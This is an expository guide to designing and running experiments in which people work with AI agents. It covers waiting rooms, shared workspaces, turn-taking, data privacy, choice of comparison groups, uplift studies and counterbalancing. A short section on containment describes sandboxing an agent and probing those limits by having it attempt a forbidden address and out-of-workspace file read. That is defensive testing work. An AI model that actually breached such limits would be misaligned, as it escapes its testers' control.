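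Waiting times depend on how quickly people arrive. If they arrive at random at an average of one per minute, someone who enters an empty waiting room has about a 14% chance of still being alone after two minutes, but less than 1% after five. Rejecting pairs with slow connections lengthens the wait. Researchers can shorten it by inviting participants in batches. They can also send anyone left without a partner to a solo task or back to the recruitment website with a code for partial payment.

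In CrowdPlay, an agent can take a missing person's place if the wait is too long or a participant drops out, according to Farama Foundation's *Multi-Agent Environments and AI Agents* page. The game can then go on, but it is no longer an example of two people playing together, so the record must show when the agent took over.

Latency screening also changes who takes part. People with slow connections may differ from the rest in where they live or how much they earn, and a test that excludes them provides little evidence about users like them. Researchers should at least report how many people they excluded under each latency limit. When only one person plays, running the game in the browser makes most of this screening unnecessary.

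MUG automatically saves the observations, actions and rewards at every step. Researchers can attach their own code, called a hook, to events such as the start of a game, a single step or a player leaving. For example, a hook could record each delivery of soup or the connection delay at that moment.

The agent usually has to be slowed down too. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), who study agents for the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, note that acting on every frame gives an agent unrealistic reflexes, while acting at longer fixed intervals makes it less responsive. In Multi-User Gymnasium's example of *Overcooked* with an agent, the game runs at 30 steps per second, but the agent chooses an action only on every fifth step, or six times a second. That is close to the pace of the original Overcooked-AI games.

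Even with slower moves, the agent still reacts faster than people. If something changes at a random moment, the agent's next decision comes 83 milliseconds later on average, while people generally need 200 milliseconds or more to respond to something they see. To equalise reaction times as well, a tester can show the agent a state that is several steps old. The agent should then also train with that delay, or the test will measure how well it handles a delay it has never seen.

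### The Overcooked demonstration

McDonald and Gonzalez tried MUG with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained an agent by self-play in the smallest standard kitchen, Cramped Room. Each participant played 20 games with one partner, either this agent or another person. The experiment took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50, plus a bonus of three cents per dish, up to $1.50.

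The study recruited 29 people to play with the agent and 20 pairs of people to play with each other. It excluded anyone who did nothing in at least 97.5% of steps or was away from the page for 90% of a game, which left 23 people with the agent and 18 human pairs.

The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per game when it played with a copy of itself and was slowed to act on every fifth step. Human-agent teams delivered substantially fewer, and their scores did not change significantly over the 20 games, while human pairs improved steadily. Carroll and colleagues had found a similar drop when self-play agents played with a person instead of a copy of themselves.

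The games ran on the server, so they don't show how well rollback works with people. Network delay affected the person but neither copy of the agent, so it may account for some of the drop from 7.5 dishes.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that scores with the agent stayed flat because it can do most of the work alone. People probably kept learning, but the agent's skill hid their progress. Pairs of people, by contrast, had to develop a shared strategy from nothing. The deliveries fit this explanation, since people delivered a growing share of the dishes over time while the total stayed level. This would happen if they were taking over work the agent would otherwise have done.

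But the agent's skill cannot be the whole explanation, because two copies of the agent delivered more dishes than a person and the agent did, so a person's progress could still have raised the score. Another possible explanation is that only the person could learn their partner's habits, whereas in a human pair both players can. Running the agent with a cook who never moves would help to tell these explanations apart without needing participants. If the agent delivered as many dishes that way, people were adding nothing to the total. If it delivered far fewer, people were contributing from the start, and their failure to improve would need a different explanation.

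McDonald and Gonzalez also recruited the two groups through separate advertisements instead of randomly assigning people to a human or an agent partner, so the groups may have differed before anyone played. The exclusions may reflect such a difference. The rules removed 6 of the 29 people who played with the agent (21%). If the same share of people in the other group had been inactive or absent, about seven of the 20 pairs would have included at least one of them, but only two pairs dropped out. People may pay more attention when another person depends on them, or the two advertisements may have attracted different people. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

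### Pretending to look for a partner

An agent is ready immediately, but a human partner may take a while to arrive, so participants who started at once could guess that their partner was a program. To prevent this, McDonald and Gonzalez showed participants paired with the agent a simulated waiting room for a random time between 5 and 25 seconds. Human pairs waited in a real one for at least 5 seconds. Afterwards, all participants said whether they thought their partner had been a person or an AI.

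The simulated waiting room keeps the start of the experiment similar for both groups and removes an obvious clue that the partner is an agent. This matters because people may be more patient with a partner they believe to be human, or try harder not to let them down. The groups can still differ, because a real wait can be much longer than 25 seconds and people who give up during it are lost only from the group with human partners. The agent's movements may also reveal what it is within a few games.

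The waiting room is mildly deceptive because it implies a search for a partner that is not taking place. The university's ethics board approved the study, and a few seconds of pretended waiting probably does little harm. Researchers should still tell participants afterwards what kind of partner they had. Running many such studies could also teach regular participants to distrust the waiting room, which would defeat its purpose.

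A different design would avoid the pretence and also fix the recruitment problem. Participants all learn from the same advertisement that their partner may be a person or a program, and all enter the same real waiting room. When two people are present, the software randomly assigns them to play with each other or each with an agent. Both groups therefore have the same waits and the same dropout of impatient people before play begins. This design takes more of participants' time, because people who will play with an agent still have to wait for another person to arrive.

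Concealing the partner's identity makes sense when a study compares an agent with a human teammate. If the study measures how well people will work with a product they know is an AI, participants should know that their partner is an AI, and the game can start as soon as it loads.

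## Running shared work between people and language-model agents

In *Overcooked*, the game's rules fix what each cook can do and when. When a person and an agent plan a trip or write a report together, the platform's designer has to decide who sees what, who may edit, and what prompts the agent to act. Each decision affects the result, and a developer can easily mistake that effect for a quality of the agent.

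### A workspace with shared and private parts

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source platform for planning trips, analysing tables of data, and writing the "related work" sections of research papers, which describe earlier studies. The person uses a web page with a chat panel next to a workspace. Both the person and the agent can use the tools and edit the result.

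Some parts of the workspace are shared and others are private. In trip planning, both sides see the editor that holds the itinerary, but each sees only its own search results and distance calculations. In data analysis everything is shared, including the notebook in which both sides run code. The software processes every action in the same way:

observation, reward, done, private = step(role, action)

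The role identifies who acted. The function returns the new view of the workspace, a score, whether the session is over, and whether the change is private to whoever made it.

Two actions exist only for coordination: sending a message and waiting. The agent needs waiting as an explicit option because it has to choose an action each time the software calls it. It also needs to know when something has happened. A person can watch the screen, but a language model does nothing between calls, so the platform sends notifications for four kinds of event:

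1. a change to a shared part, which goes to both sides
2. a change to a private part, which goes only to its owner
3. a message, which goes to its recipients
4. a period in which nobody does anything, which goes to both sides

After a notification, the agent can use a tool, write a message or wait. Neither side has to wait for the other, and either can send several messages in a row. Shao and colleagues chose this arrangement because people doing real work want to make progress in parallel and step in when they notice a problem.

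### Planning a week in London

One participant used Collaborative Gym to plan a week in London. The published record groups the tool actions that took place between messages.

| Person | Agent | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web twice | Runs nine searches, then writes a first plan | Each side gets its own search results, and both see the plan |
| Asks for a business-class flight with a flat bed | Edits the plan | The agent gets the message, and both see the edit |
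| | Announces the draft, then announces it again in similar words | The person gets both messages |
| Explains that the seven days include travel | Edits the plan four times without comment | The agent gets the message, and both see the edits |
| Asks about the British Museum, then the Tower of London | Answers each question | Each side gets the other's messages |
| Asks for flight times, then runs four searches and checks a distance | Runs seven searches and edits the plan twice | Both see the edits, but not each other's searches |
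| Asks for options for day six | Answers both requests in one message | Each side gets the other's message |
| Asks for the options to go into the plan, edits it too, and checks five distances | Edits the plan and reports the update | Both see the edits |
| Makes two last edits and ends the session | | Both see the edits |

Because both sides could act at any time, the person was able to ask about day six before the agent had answered the question about flights. The agent was also able to announce its draft twice, which strict turn-taking would have prevented. Searches were private, so neither side could tell whether the other was already looking for the same thing. The person sent seven messages and took 15 actions in the workspace, so a chat transcript alone would omit most of what the person did.

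### Results with simulated and real users

Shao and colleagues first tested agents with GPT-4o as a simulated user, on about 100 tasks of each kind. The simulated user had information that the agent lacked, such as a budget limit. The trip-planning and paper searches ran on fixed databases. An autonomous agent did the same tasks alone. The best collaborative agent had an extra planning step, in which it first chose whether to act, write a message or wait. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this step raised the share of trips with a finished plan from 67.7% to 94.1%.

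The table compares GPT-4o working alone and with the simulated user, using the planning step. Quality runs from 0 to 1. The last column counts sessions that produced nothing as 0.

| Task | Delivered a result: alone / with user | Quality of delivered results | Quality over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87.3% / 73.5% | 0.591 / 0.667 | 0.516 / 0.490 |
| Related work | 96.0% / 97.0% | 0.583 / 0.658 | 0.560 / 0.638 |
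| Data analysis | 99.1% / 89.1% | 0.408 / 0.434 | 0.404 / 0.387 |

Shao and colleagues report the quality of delivered results, which was higher with collaboration than with the agent working alone on all three tasks. Across all sessions, including those that delivered nothing, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the simulated user than alone on two of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved on trip planning, from 0.571 alone to 0.642 with the simulated user.

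GPT-4o never reached its limit of 30 actions in trip planning, so its missing trips cannot be due to running out of steps, which Shao and colleagues suggest happened to some teams. Some simulated users may have declared the task finished while the editor was still empty.

The human study used the GPT-4o agent with the planning step and had 99 participants and 50 sessions per task. The researchers sought people who currently needed such work done or had relevant expertise. All 150 sessions produced a result, which participants then compared with what an autonomous agent had made from their opening request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of trips, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections (95% interval 53% to 79%). Satisfaction with the collaboration averaged 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis but only 3.06 for related work, where users often had firm views on how to organise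 the literature and had to direct the agent step by step.

These preferences are good evidence that people got something closer to what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the agent collaborates well, because the person did some of the work and then judged the result. An outside judge who doesn't know which result is which would remove that bias but wouldn't know what the traveller wanted, so a study could collect both ratings. It could also give the autonomous agent all the person's preferences at the start, to see how much of the advantage comes from information alone.

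The simulated sessions looked fairly realistic. When annotators thought they could tell a simulated session from a real one, they were right only 56.9% of the time. Yet more than a quarter of GPT-4o's simulated trip-planning sessions ended without a plan, while none of the real ones did. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap, but this is another case in which a simulated user sounds human yet leads to different outcomes than real users do.

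### Common failures

Shao and colleagues also labelled the failures in 150 real and 150 simulated sessions. Communication failures appeared in 65% of the real sessions. Agents gave no progress report or notice that they had finished (33%), or acted without confirming first (29%). In 40% of real sessions the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. Planning failures, such as repeated or forgotten steps, appeared in 39%.

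The detailed kinds of failure ranked similarly by frequency with people and in simulation (a rank correlation of 0.80). But failures to recognise the limits of the tools or data were about twice as common with people (28%) as in simulation (13%). The biggest difference was in agents accepting requests without checking that they were feasible (13% against 3%). A likely reason is that the simulated tasks came from benchmarks built to be solvable with the available tools, whereas people ask for whatever they need.

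The platform can cause or prevent some of these failures. Shao and colleagues note that showing the agent's actions on screen as they happen would reduce complaints about missing progress reports. A developer who sees such complaints should check what the interface shows before retraining the agent. The percentages come from tests of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current agents may fail less often.

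### A test of strict turn-taking

To check whether letting the person and the agent act at any time helped, Shao and colleagues built a version in which they had to take turns. The web page blocked the person's actions during the agent's turn, and either side could pass. Twenty professional travel planners and 20 data analysts tried both versions.

The travel planners were more satisfied with free timing than with turn-taking (3.95 vs. 3.55 out of 5), and 14 of the 20 preferred it. Their ratings of the finished plans barely differed (0.84 vs. 0.81). But every participant used the turn-taking version first. By the second session they knew the tools and how the agent behaved, which could have raised their satisfaction whichever version came second. The 14 to 6 split could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). Starting half the participants with free timing would have separated the effect of practice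 from that of the design.

### Pairit and the experiment in one file

Collaborative Gym suits a researcher who wants to add an agent or a task. It offers less help with the rest of an experiment, such as consent forms, random assignment and matching people with each other. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) puts all of this into one text file that describes the experiment as a graph. Each page is a node, and the links between pages depend on what participants do or which group they are in. Before the study runs, the software checks the file for errors such as a link to a page that doesn't exist. Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium, the company that maintains Pairit. They compare it with five other platforms in a table where only Pairit has full marks for every feature.

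Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people write a better hiring recommendation with another person or with an agent. A minimal file would need six parts:

1. **Consent.** A page explains what the platform records and that the partner may be a person or an AI.
2. **Waiting room.** The software matches people in twos. Anyone still alone after five minutes goes to an exit page and gets paid.
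3. **Random assignment.** The software assigns each matched pair to "human partner" or "AI partner" and stores the result.
4. **Work with a person.** The pair share one chat and one document, which both can edit, and a timer ends the task after ten minutes.
5. **Work with an agent.** Each member of the pair gets a separate chat and document, with the same timer. This part also specifies the agent's model, instructions, trigger and editing permission.
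6. **Survey.** Everyone answers the same questions before the final page.

Random assignment comes after matching so that impatient people drop out of both groups equally, as in the shared waiting room suggested for *Overcooked*. Sending people without a partner straight to the agent would bias the comparison, because the AI group would have too many people who arrived at quiet times.

In Pairit, a trigger gives the agent a chance to speak when someone enters the chat, after every message, or after every few messages. The researcher can also require the agent to judge first whether a reply is needed. All three triggers depend on the chat, so a person who rewrites the document without sending a message doesn't activate the agent. In Collaborative Gym, the same edit would produce a notification. An agent that seems inattentive in Pairit may never have had a chance to respond.

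The agent's built-in tools let it edit the document, change a stored value (such as "agreement reached") and end the chat. Researchers can give editing rights to the person, the agent or both. By changing only this setting, they could test whether an agent helps more when it can edit directly than when it can only make suggestions.

Pairit records document edits keystroke by keystroke, along with messages, clicks and waiting times. For every model call, it stores the model's name, settings, instructions and output. Researchers can use these records to see who wrote a sentence and who later deleted it. An earlier version of the platform handled an advertising experiment with 2,234 people, so the basic design can support large studies. Ju and Aral do not claim that the current file format could run that experiment unchanged.

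### Platforms for larger groups

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform from Google that lets researchers set up experiments with groups of any size through menus instead of code. In its first year, researchers used 88 accounts to create 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. Many of the experiments were test runs. Of the 222 from the last six months, 74% had no participants, and 39% included a language model.

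In Deliberate Lab, an agent can be a mediator, which only reads and writes chat messages, or an agent participant, which goes through the study as a person would, including surveys and rankings. Early agents replied so fast that they dominated conversations, so the designers gave them a typing speed. According to Deliberate Lab's *Agent design* page, an agent participant generates a reply, waits as long as typing it would take, and posts it only if no other agent has answered in the meantime. This stops several agents from answering at once, but it also favours short replies. If two agents start typing together at 60 words per minute, a ten-word reply appears after ten seconds and the other agent's 30-word reply is discarded, even if it is better. A reply can also be out of date when it appears, because the agent wrote it before the wait.

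In *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open platform for repeating classic teamwork experiments with agents in place of some of the human participants. The platform sends each agent a summary of what a person in the same position could see. It then checks the agent's chosen action against the rules and returns an error message if the action is invalid, so the agent can try again.

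Two small studies tested it with 16 people each. In one, a person traded shapes with five agents. In the other, a person and two agents each received different facts about the best of three pilots, then chose one together. In half of these sessions, the agents responded only when the person wrote something. In the other half, they reviewed the conversation every 30 seconds and could speak unprompted. Accuracy was 8.3% with the passive agents and 16.7% with the proactive ones. With eight teams of three in each condition, that is two and four correct votes out of 24, a difference far too small to show that proactive agents help. Passive agents started on a question at once, while proactive agents took an average of 15 seconds to reach their next review and start on it.

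| Platform | People and agents | What agents may do | What prompts an agent | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym | One of each in the experiments | Use task tools, edit, write messages, wait | Shared changes, its own results, messages, inactivity | Actions, messages, final ratings |
| Pairit | Any number | Chat, edit documents, change stored values, end a chat | Someone joining, every message, or every few messages | Keystrokes, messages, clicks, full model calls |
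| Deliberate Lab | Any number | Chat; agent participants also complete surveys and rankings | A new message or a new stage of the study | Messages, survey answers, study settings, model calls |
| Yao and colleagues' platform | One person with two or five agents in the studies | Any action the researcher has defined, such as a trade or a vote | A fixed interval or a message | Actions, messages, and agents' inputs and outputs on one timeline |

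### What each design choice can distort

Strict turn-taking makes a session easy to analyse because each action follows one known event. It suits tasks that people would normally do in a chat. When the work is on a shared document, it forces one side to sit idle and hides how well the agent handles interruptions. Letting both sides act at any time allows interruptions, but the results then depend on the model's speed. For example, a fast agent may rewrite a paragraph before the person has finished reading it. If a study compares agents on something other than speed, they should all have the same response delay.

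In a shared workspace, people can correct a small mistake themselves instead of describing it. In Collaborative Gym, 21% to 32% of participants' actions were direct changes or searches rather than messages or waiting. However, one side can overwrite the other, and readers can't tell from the finished document who did what unless the platform has recorded every edit. Separate workspaces keep the contributions apart, but each side then has to explain its work in messages, and a good agent may look bad because the person described a table poorly.

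Tools supplied by the platform are the same for everyone and leave a complete record. But an experienced analyst may be slower with them, which makes the agent seem more useful than it would be if the analyst were using their own tools. Letting people use their own tools avoids this but leaves gaps in the record, and those tools may include another AI. Qian and colleagues mention participants who paste in answers from language models, and Deliberate Lab's *Changelog* (2025) lists a setting that blocks pasting in chat. In shared work, people also paste for good reasons, such as adding a reference or a line of code, so recording what they paste is usually better than forbidding it.

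Hiding that a partner is an AI can make a comparison with human partners fairer, but the disguise can also change how the agent behaves. Yao and colleagues told their agents to behave like real participants, avoid formal language and write as people do in text messages. A developer who tested a product this way would be testing instructions that customers never encounter. The disguise may also fail. Participants in the trading study still rated the agents as machine-like, and in Deliberate Lab, agents with names like "Anonymous Bear" sometimes made puns on those names until the designers told them not to. A product test needs no disguise, so the agent should have the instructions it will have after release.

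### When a model changes, stalls or disappears

Most of these agents depend on a model that another company hosts. *Release-Hinweise zu Agents* (2026), release notes from the automation software company UiPath, announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would no longer be available from 27 February 2026 and that agents using it would move to Claude Sonnet 4.5 automatically. In the middle of an experiment, such a switch would change the agent for everyone who took part afterwards. Losing access to a model also affects replication, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four models in Collaborative Gym's simulated tests.

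To limit the damage, researchers can request a dated version of the model, as Shao and colleagues did, and record which version answered each call. They can also run all conditions at the same time, so that an unexpected change affects them equally. Researchers can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and use it as a fixed comparison. Sharing the Pairit file lets another laboratory repeat the procedure, but, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, that laboratory may not be able to get the same model.

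Researchers also need to plan for delays and failed calls. Deliberate Lab retries failed calls automatically, which lets many sessions continue but leaves the person waiting. Researchers should record every attempt so they can later tell whether people disliked the agent's answer or a 40-second wait for it.

Throwing out every session with a failed call would bias the results. If 1% of calls fail, a session with ten calls has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a session with 40 calls has about a 33% chance. The exclusions would remove mostly long sessions, which tend to involve harder tasks or more talkative agents. It is better to keep these sessions in the main analysis and report a second result without them. Any failures that customers would also experience are part of the product's performance.

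Researchers should also avoid fixing an agent partway through the main experiment, because participants before and after the change will have worked with different agents. Deliberate Lab lets researchers pause an agent or change its prompt while a session is running, which is very useful in a pilot.

### Private data in the records

Shared work produces more sensitive records than a game does. A travel plan shows when someone will be away from home, and a related-work section can reveal unpublished research. Keystroke records also keep text that the person typed and then deleted, perhaps because it was private. Few people would expect that from an ordinary consent form, so the form should mention deleted text explicitly. It should also name the company whose model will receive the messages, and explain how long the researchers will keep the data and whether they will publish any of it.

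The platforms protect data in different ways. Pairit lets researchers switch off the recording of chats and documents. Deliberate Lab doesn't require participants to log in, gives them separate private and public identifiers, and deletes experiment data after six months, so researchers must export what they need before then. Yao and colleagues' platform stores its records locally by default, but their agents ran on GPT-4o, so each call sent the relevant messages to an outside company.

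Researchers should not collect keystrokes unless they need them. Exported files may contain participants' recruitment IDs, which researchers should move to a separate file before sharing the data. Removing names from a transcript often doesn't anonymize it, because a detailed itinerary or research plan can still identify the participant.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

In Collaborative Gym's simulated trip planning, the agent searches a fixed database, so its mistakes affect nobody outside the simulation. The version for real users connects to live search services, and in data analysis the agent also runs code. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that asked the person whether to install a software package. Asking is good behaviour, but a participant may say yes without knowing what the package does, so the test should be safe even when the person approves the wrong thing.

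Pairit and the platform by Yao and colleagues both have a short list of permitted tools, which is a good start. Yao and colleagues also suggest that checking the format of an agent's output can prevent toxic messages. A format check can reject a trade with no price, but it will accept an insult or a request for a password if the message has the right fields, so catching those takes a separate check of the content. Pairit runs custom web pages in a sealed frame without network access. This restricts the pages' code but not the agent, which runs on the server.

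When an agent can run code, the tester should give each session a temporary machine with copies of the participant's files and no passwords. The machine should be able to reach only the outside services the task needs, and the tester should delete it afterwards. Searches can be live, but bookings, payments and emails should go to simulated services that record each attempt. Before recruiting participants, the tester can check these limits by instructing the agent to open a forbidden address and read a file outside the workspace. Both attempts should fail and appear in the record.

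## Choosing participants, tasks and comparison groups

A developer with a working platform must also decide who will use it, what they will do, and what to compare their results with. Researchers who run uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do, face the same decisions. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these researchers about their methods. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

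### Who takes part

A developer can recruit hundreds of crowd workers within days through websites such as Prolific. They are a reasonable sample of people using an agent for the first time, but not of people who know the work. Someone who has never reviewed a contract won't notice that the agent missed a clause, so a developer can learn little from crowd workers about how much a lawyer's checking improves the agent's work. Crowd workers may also report high satisfaction with bad work.

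Professionals notice such errors, but their time is expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The results may hold for junior staff, but a partner with 20 years' experience would probably give the agent different instructions and reject different outputs. In studies of misuse, researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

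Existing users bring their own habits and needs, so they are the right group for testing whether an update improves a product for its current customers. Their responses are a poor predictor of how new customers will respond, because the people who found the agent useless have already stopped using it.

Experience with AI matters in all three groups. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first, but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it. A developer should therefore decide whether the test is about how people perform today or how they will perform after practice. For results about today's users, it's best to measure experience before the test and randomise separately within each level of experience, so that one agent doesn't get most of the experts. Training everyone first reduces the differences between participants, but the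 results then describe trained users.

### Which tasks they do

Role-played instructions, like those in τ-bench, give everyone the same goal and a fixed right answer, but the participant has nothing at stake.

Assigned professional work is closer to a real job and still allows a direct comparison, because people in different groups do the same tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave each of 500 people from Prolific one of four tasks, with or without access to a language model. AI graders scored the answers against a rubric for each task. If participants don't normally do that kind of work, any difference between the groups may not apply to people who do.

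Participants who bring their own problems, as some of the travellers in Collaborative Gym did, know the background and care about the result. But the problems differ in difficulty and have no answer key, and participants may pick problems they expect the agent to handle well. The tester should have them describe each task before they learn which agent they will get, so that the agent doesn't affect which task they choose or how ambitiously they define it.

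The choice of tasks can change the measured benefit even when every measurement is accurate. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a dashboard would take an analyst ten hours to build but is worth only two hours of her time. Without AI, she doesn't build it. With an agent it takes one hour, so she does. She is ten times as fast on this task but gains only one hour's worth of value. Tests on the tasks people do now therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit, while tests on the tasks they did before AI leave out the value of new work like the dashboard.

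### What to compare with

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone, with their usual tools | Does the agent help? | Whether the agent would do better without the person |
| The agent alone | Does the person add anything? | Whether the person would do as well without the agent |
| Two people | Can an agent take a colleague's place? | Whether one person alone would do as well as either pair |
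| Another agent | Which agent should people get? | Whether people need an agent at all |

A study can include several of these comparisons, but each extra group needs its own participants.

Evaluators also need to define "the person alone". A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the measured benefit depends on which tools the comparison group keeps. Search engines now often use AI too. For a product decision, the fairest comparison is usually whatever people would use without the agent, even if that includes another AI.

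Participants generally know whether they are working with an AI, and what they expect from it may make them try harder or give up sooner. This is a problem for a study of the model's ability, but less of one for a product test, since customers will have expectations too. When comparing two agents, the tester can hide their names, which removes most of the effect of reputation.

### An agent in place of a colleague

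In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either another person or an agent. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. In October 2024 they recruited 2,500 people in the United States through Prolific, matching the population's mix of genders and ethnicities, and paid them $9 each. After dropouts and exclusions, the analysis covers 2,234 people, of whom 1,258 worked with an agent and 976 with another person.

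Participants had 40 minutes on the Pairit platform to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each ad had a headline, a main text, a description and an image, either chosen from seven stock pictures or generated with an image model. Submitting more ads improved participants' chance of winning a $100 prize, unless the quality was low. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or an AI agent until afterwards.

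People working with the agent sent 56% more messages than people working with a person. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. They also submitted 50% more ads per person, about 5.8 compared with 3.8 for people in human pairs, calculated from the published totals. But human pairs submitted more ads per team, about 7.6 compared with 5.8 for a person and an agent.

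Another 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Text from people working with the agent scored 0.32 points higher, but their images scored 0.14 points lower. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either group's ads.

Ju and Aral then tested 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two groups' ads did not differ clearly in click rate, cost per click or how long people viewed the report after clicking. Allowing for the margin of error, the click rate for ads made with the agent was between about 6% lower and 4% higher than for the other ads, so a large difference is unlikely.

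Ju and Aral argue that the agent did help, because ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that the improvement in text raised the click rate by about 1%. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the groups. They did not randomise the quality of the text, so ads with better text may have differed in other ways. X's software also chose who saw each ad.

The higher output per person has several possible explanations. Both people in a human pair had to confirm every submission, which slows a team down however good its members are. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, so it supports a claim about replacing a colleague with an agent but cannot show how much the agent contributed. The agent nearly doubled a person's output if that person would have made three ads alone, but it added nothing if they would have made six,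 in which case the human pairs were losing time to coordination.

The two groups also lost different numbers of people. The software assigned participants to a group on arrival, before they had a partner. If it divided them evenly, about 1,250 started in each group, so almost all the losses came from the human pairs. People assigned to those pairs had to wait for a partner, and Ju and Aral excluded 83 of their sessions because someone left. The remaining groups were similar in age, gender and employment, though they may have differed in patience. Dropout can hardly explain the whole result, since the missing people would have had to make about 13 ads each to close the gap.

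Concealing the partner's identity worked badly. Among those who answered the question about whether their partner was a human or an AI, 94.5% of people with an agent were correct, but only 57.4% of people with a human partner were. Choosing the middle of the scale counted as an answer of AI. Many people in the comparison group may therefore have treated their human partner as a machine.

### Developers with and without AI

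METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a well-known comparison with people working alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large software projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Together, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour.

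When the developers could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When they could not, they still had search engines. Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

S was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economics experts had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

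Defining the tasks before the coin flip mattered because counting lines of code would have shown a gain. Developers produced 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference in time from 34% to 19%.

The METR uplift study's result applies to a narrow setting. The developers had more knowledge of their projects than any AI, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues caution that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumes that results would vary between repetitions as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, the result of a repeat could plausibly range from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase.

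METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) estimated from more than 800 tasks that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low.

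Some developers refused to take part in the study because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thinks these were the people who expected the most from it. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

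The effect of holding back tasks is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on ten of them and 50% on the other ten, an average of 30%. If she withholds five of the second kind, the average saving on the remaining 15 is

(10 × 10% + 5 × 50%) / 15 ≈ 23%.

Randomisation makes the comparison valid here, but only for the tasks that entered the study. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting for the tasks that were left out.

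Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Asking people directly avoids the refusals but relies on their judgement. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR has tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were that large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

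METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

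This design compares two models, so it cannot show how much either one helps relative to working without AI. It also covers only one task, with a clear measure of success that an agent can check for itself. If the agent keeps working while the person is away, eight hours of the person's time will span more than eight hours on the clock.

### When each person uses several agents

In a within-person design, each participant works with every agent, so a skilled participant improves the results of all of them, but the order in which people use the agents matters. People get better with practice and worse when they are tired, so if everyone uses agent A first, practice improves B's results and fatigue worsens them. Shao and colleagues' test of turn-taking had this problem.

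Counterbalancing means giving different participants the agents in different orders. With two agents, half the participants start with A and half with B, so practice and fatigue affect both equally. Four agents have 24 possible orders, but four are enough:

| Participant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

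Across the four orders, each agent appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. Later participants repeat these orders. The tasks need to rotate as well, so that no agent always gets the easiest one. No participant should do the same task twice, because they would already know the solution.

Working with one agent can change how people work with the next. Counterbalancing, where half the participants start with each agent, does not remove this carry-over. Suppose agent A succeeds 60% of the time when people use it first, and agent B 70%. Practice adds 5 points to any second session. B also asks people for missing details, and they learn to supply these unprompted, which adds another 10 points when they move on to A. Both agents then succeed 75% of the time when used second, so averaging over both orders shrinks B's lead from 10 points to 5.

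| Order | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 60% | 75% |
| B then A | 75% | 70% |
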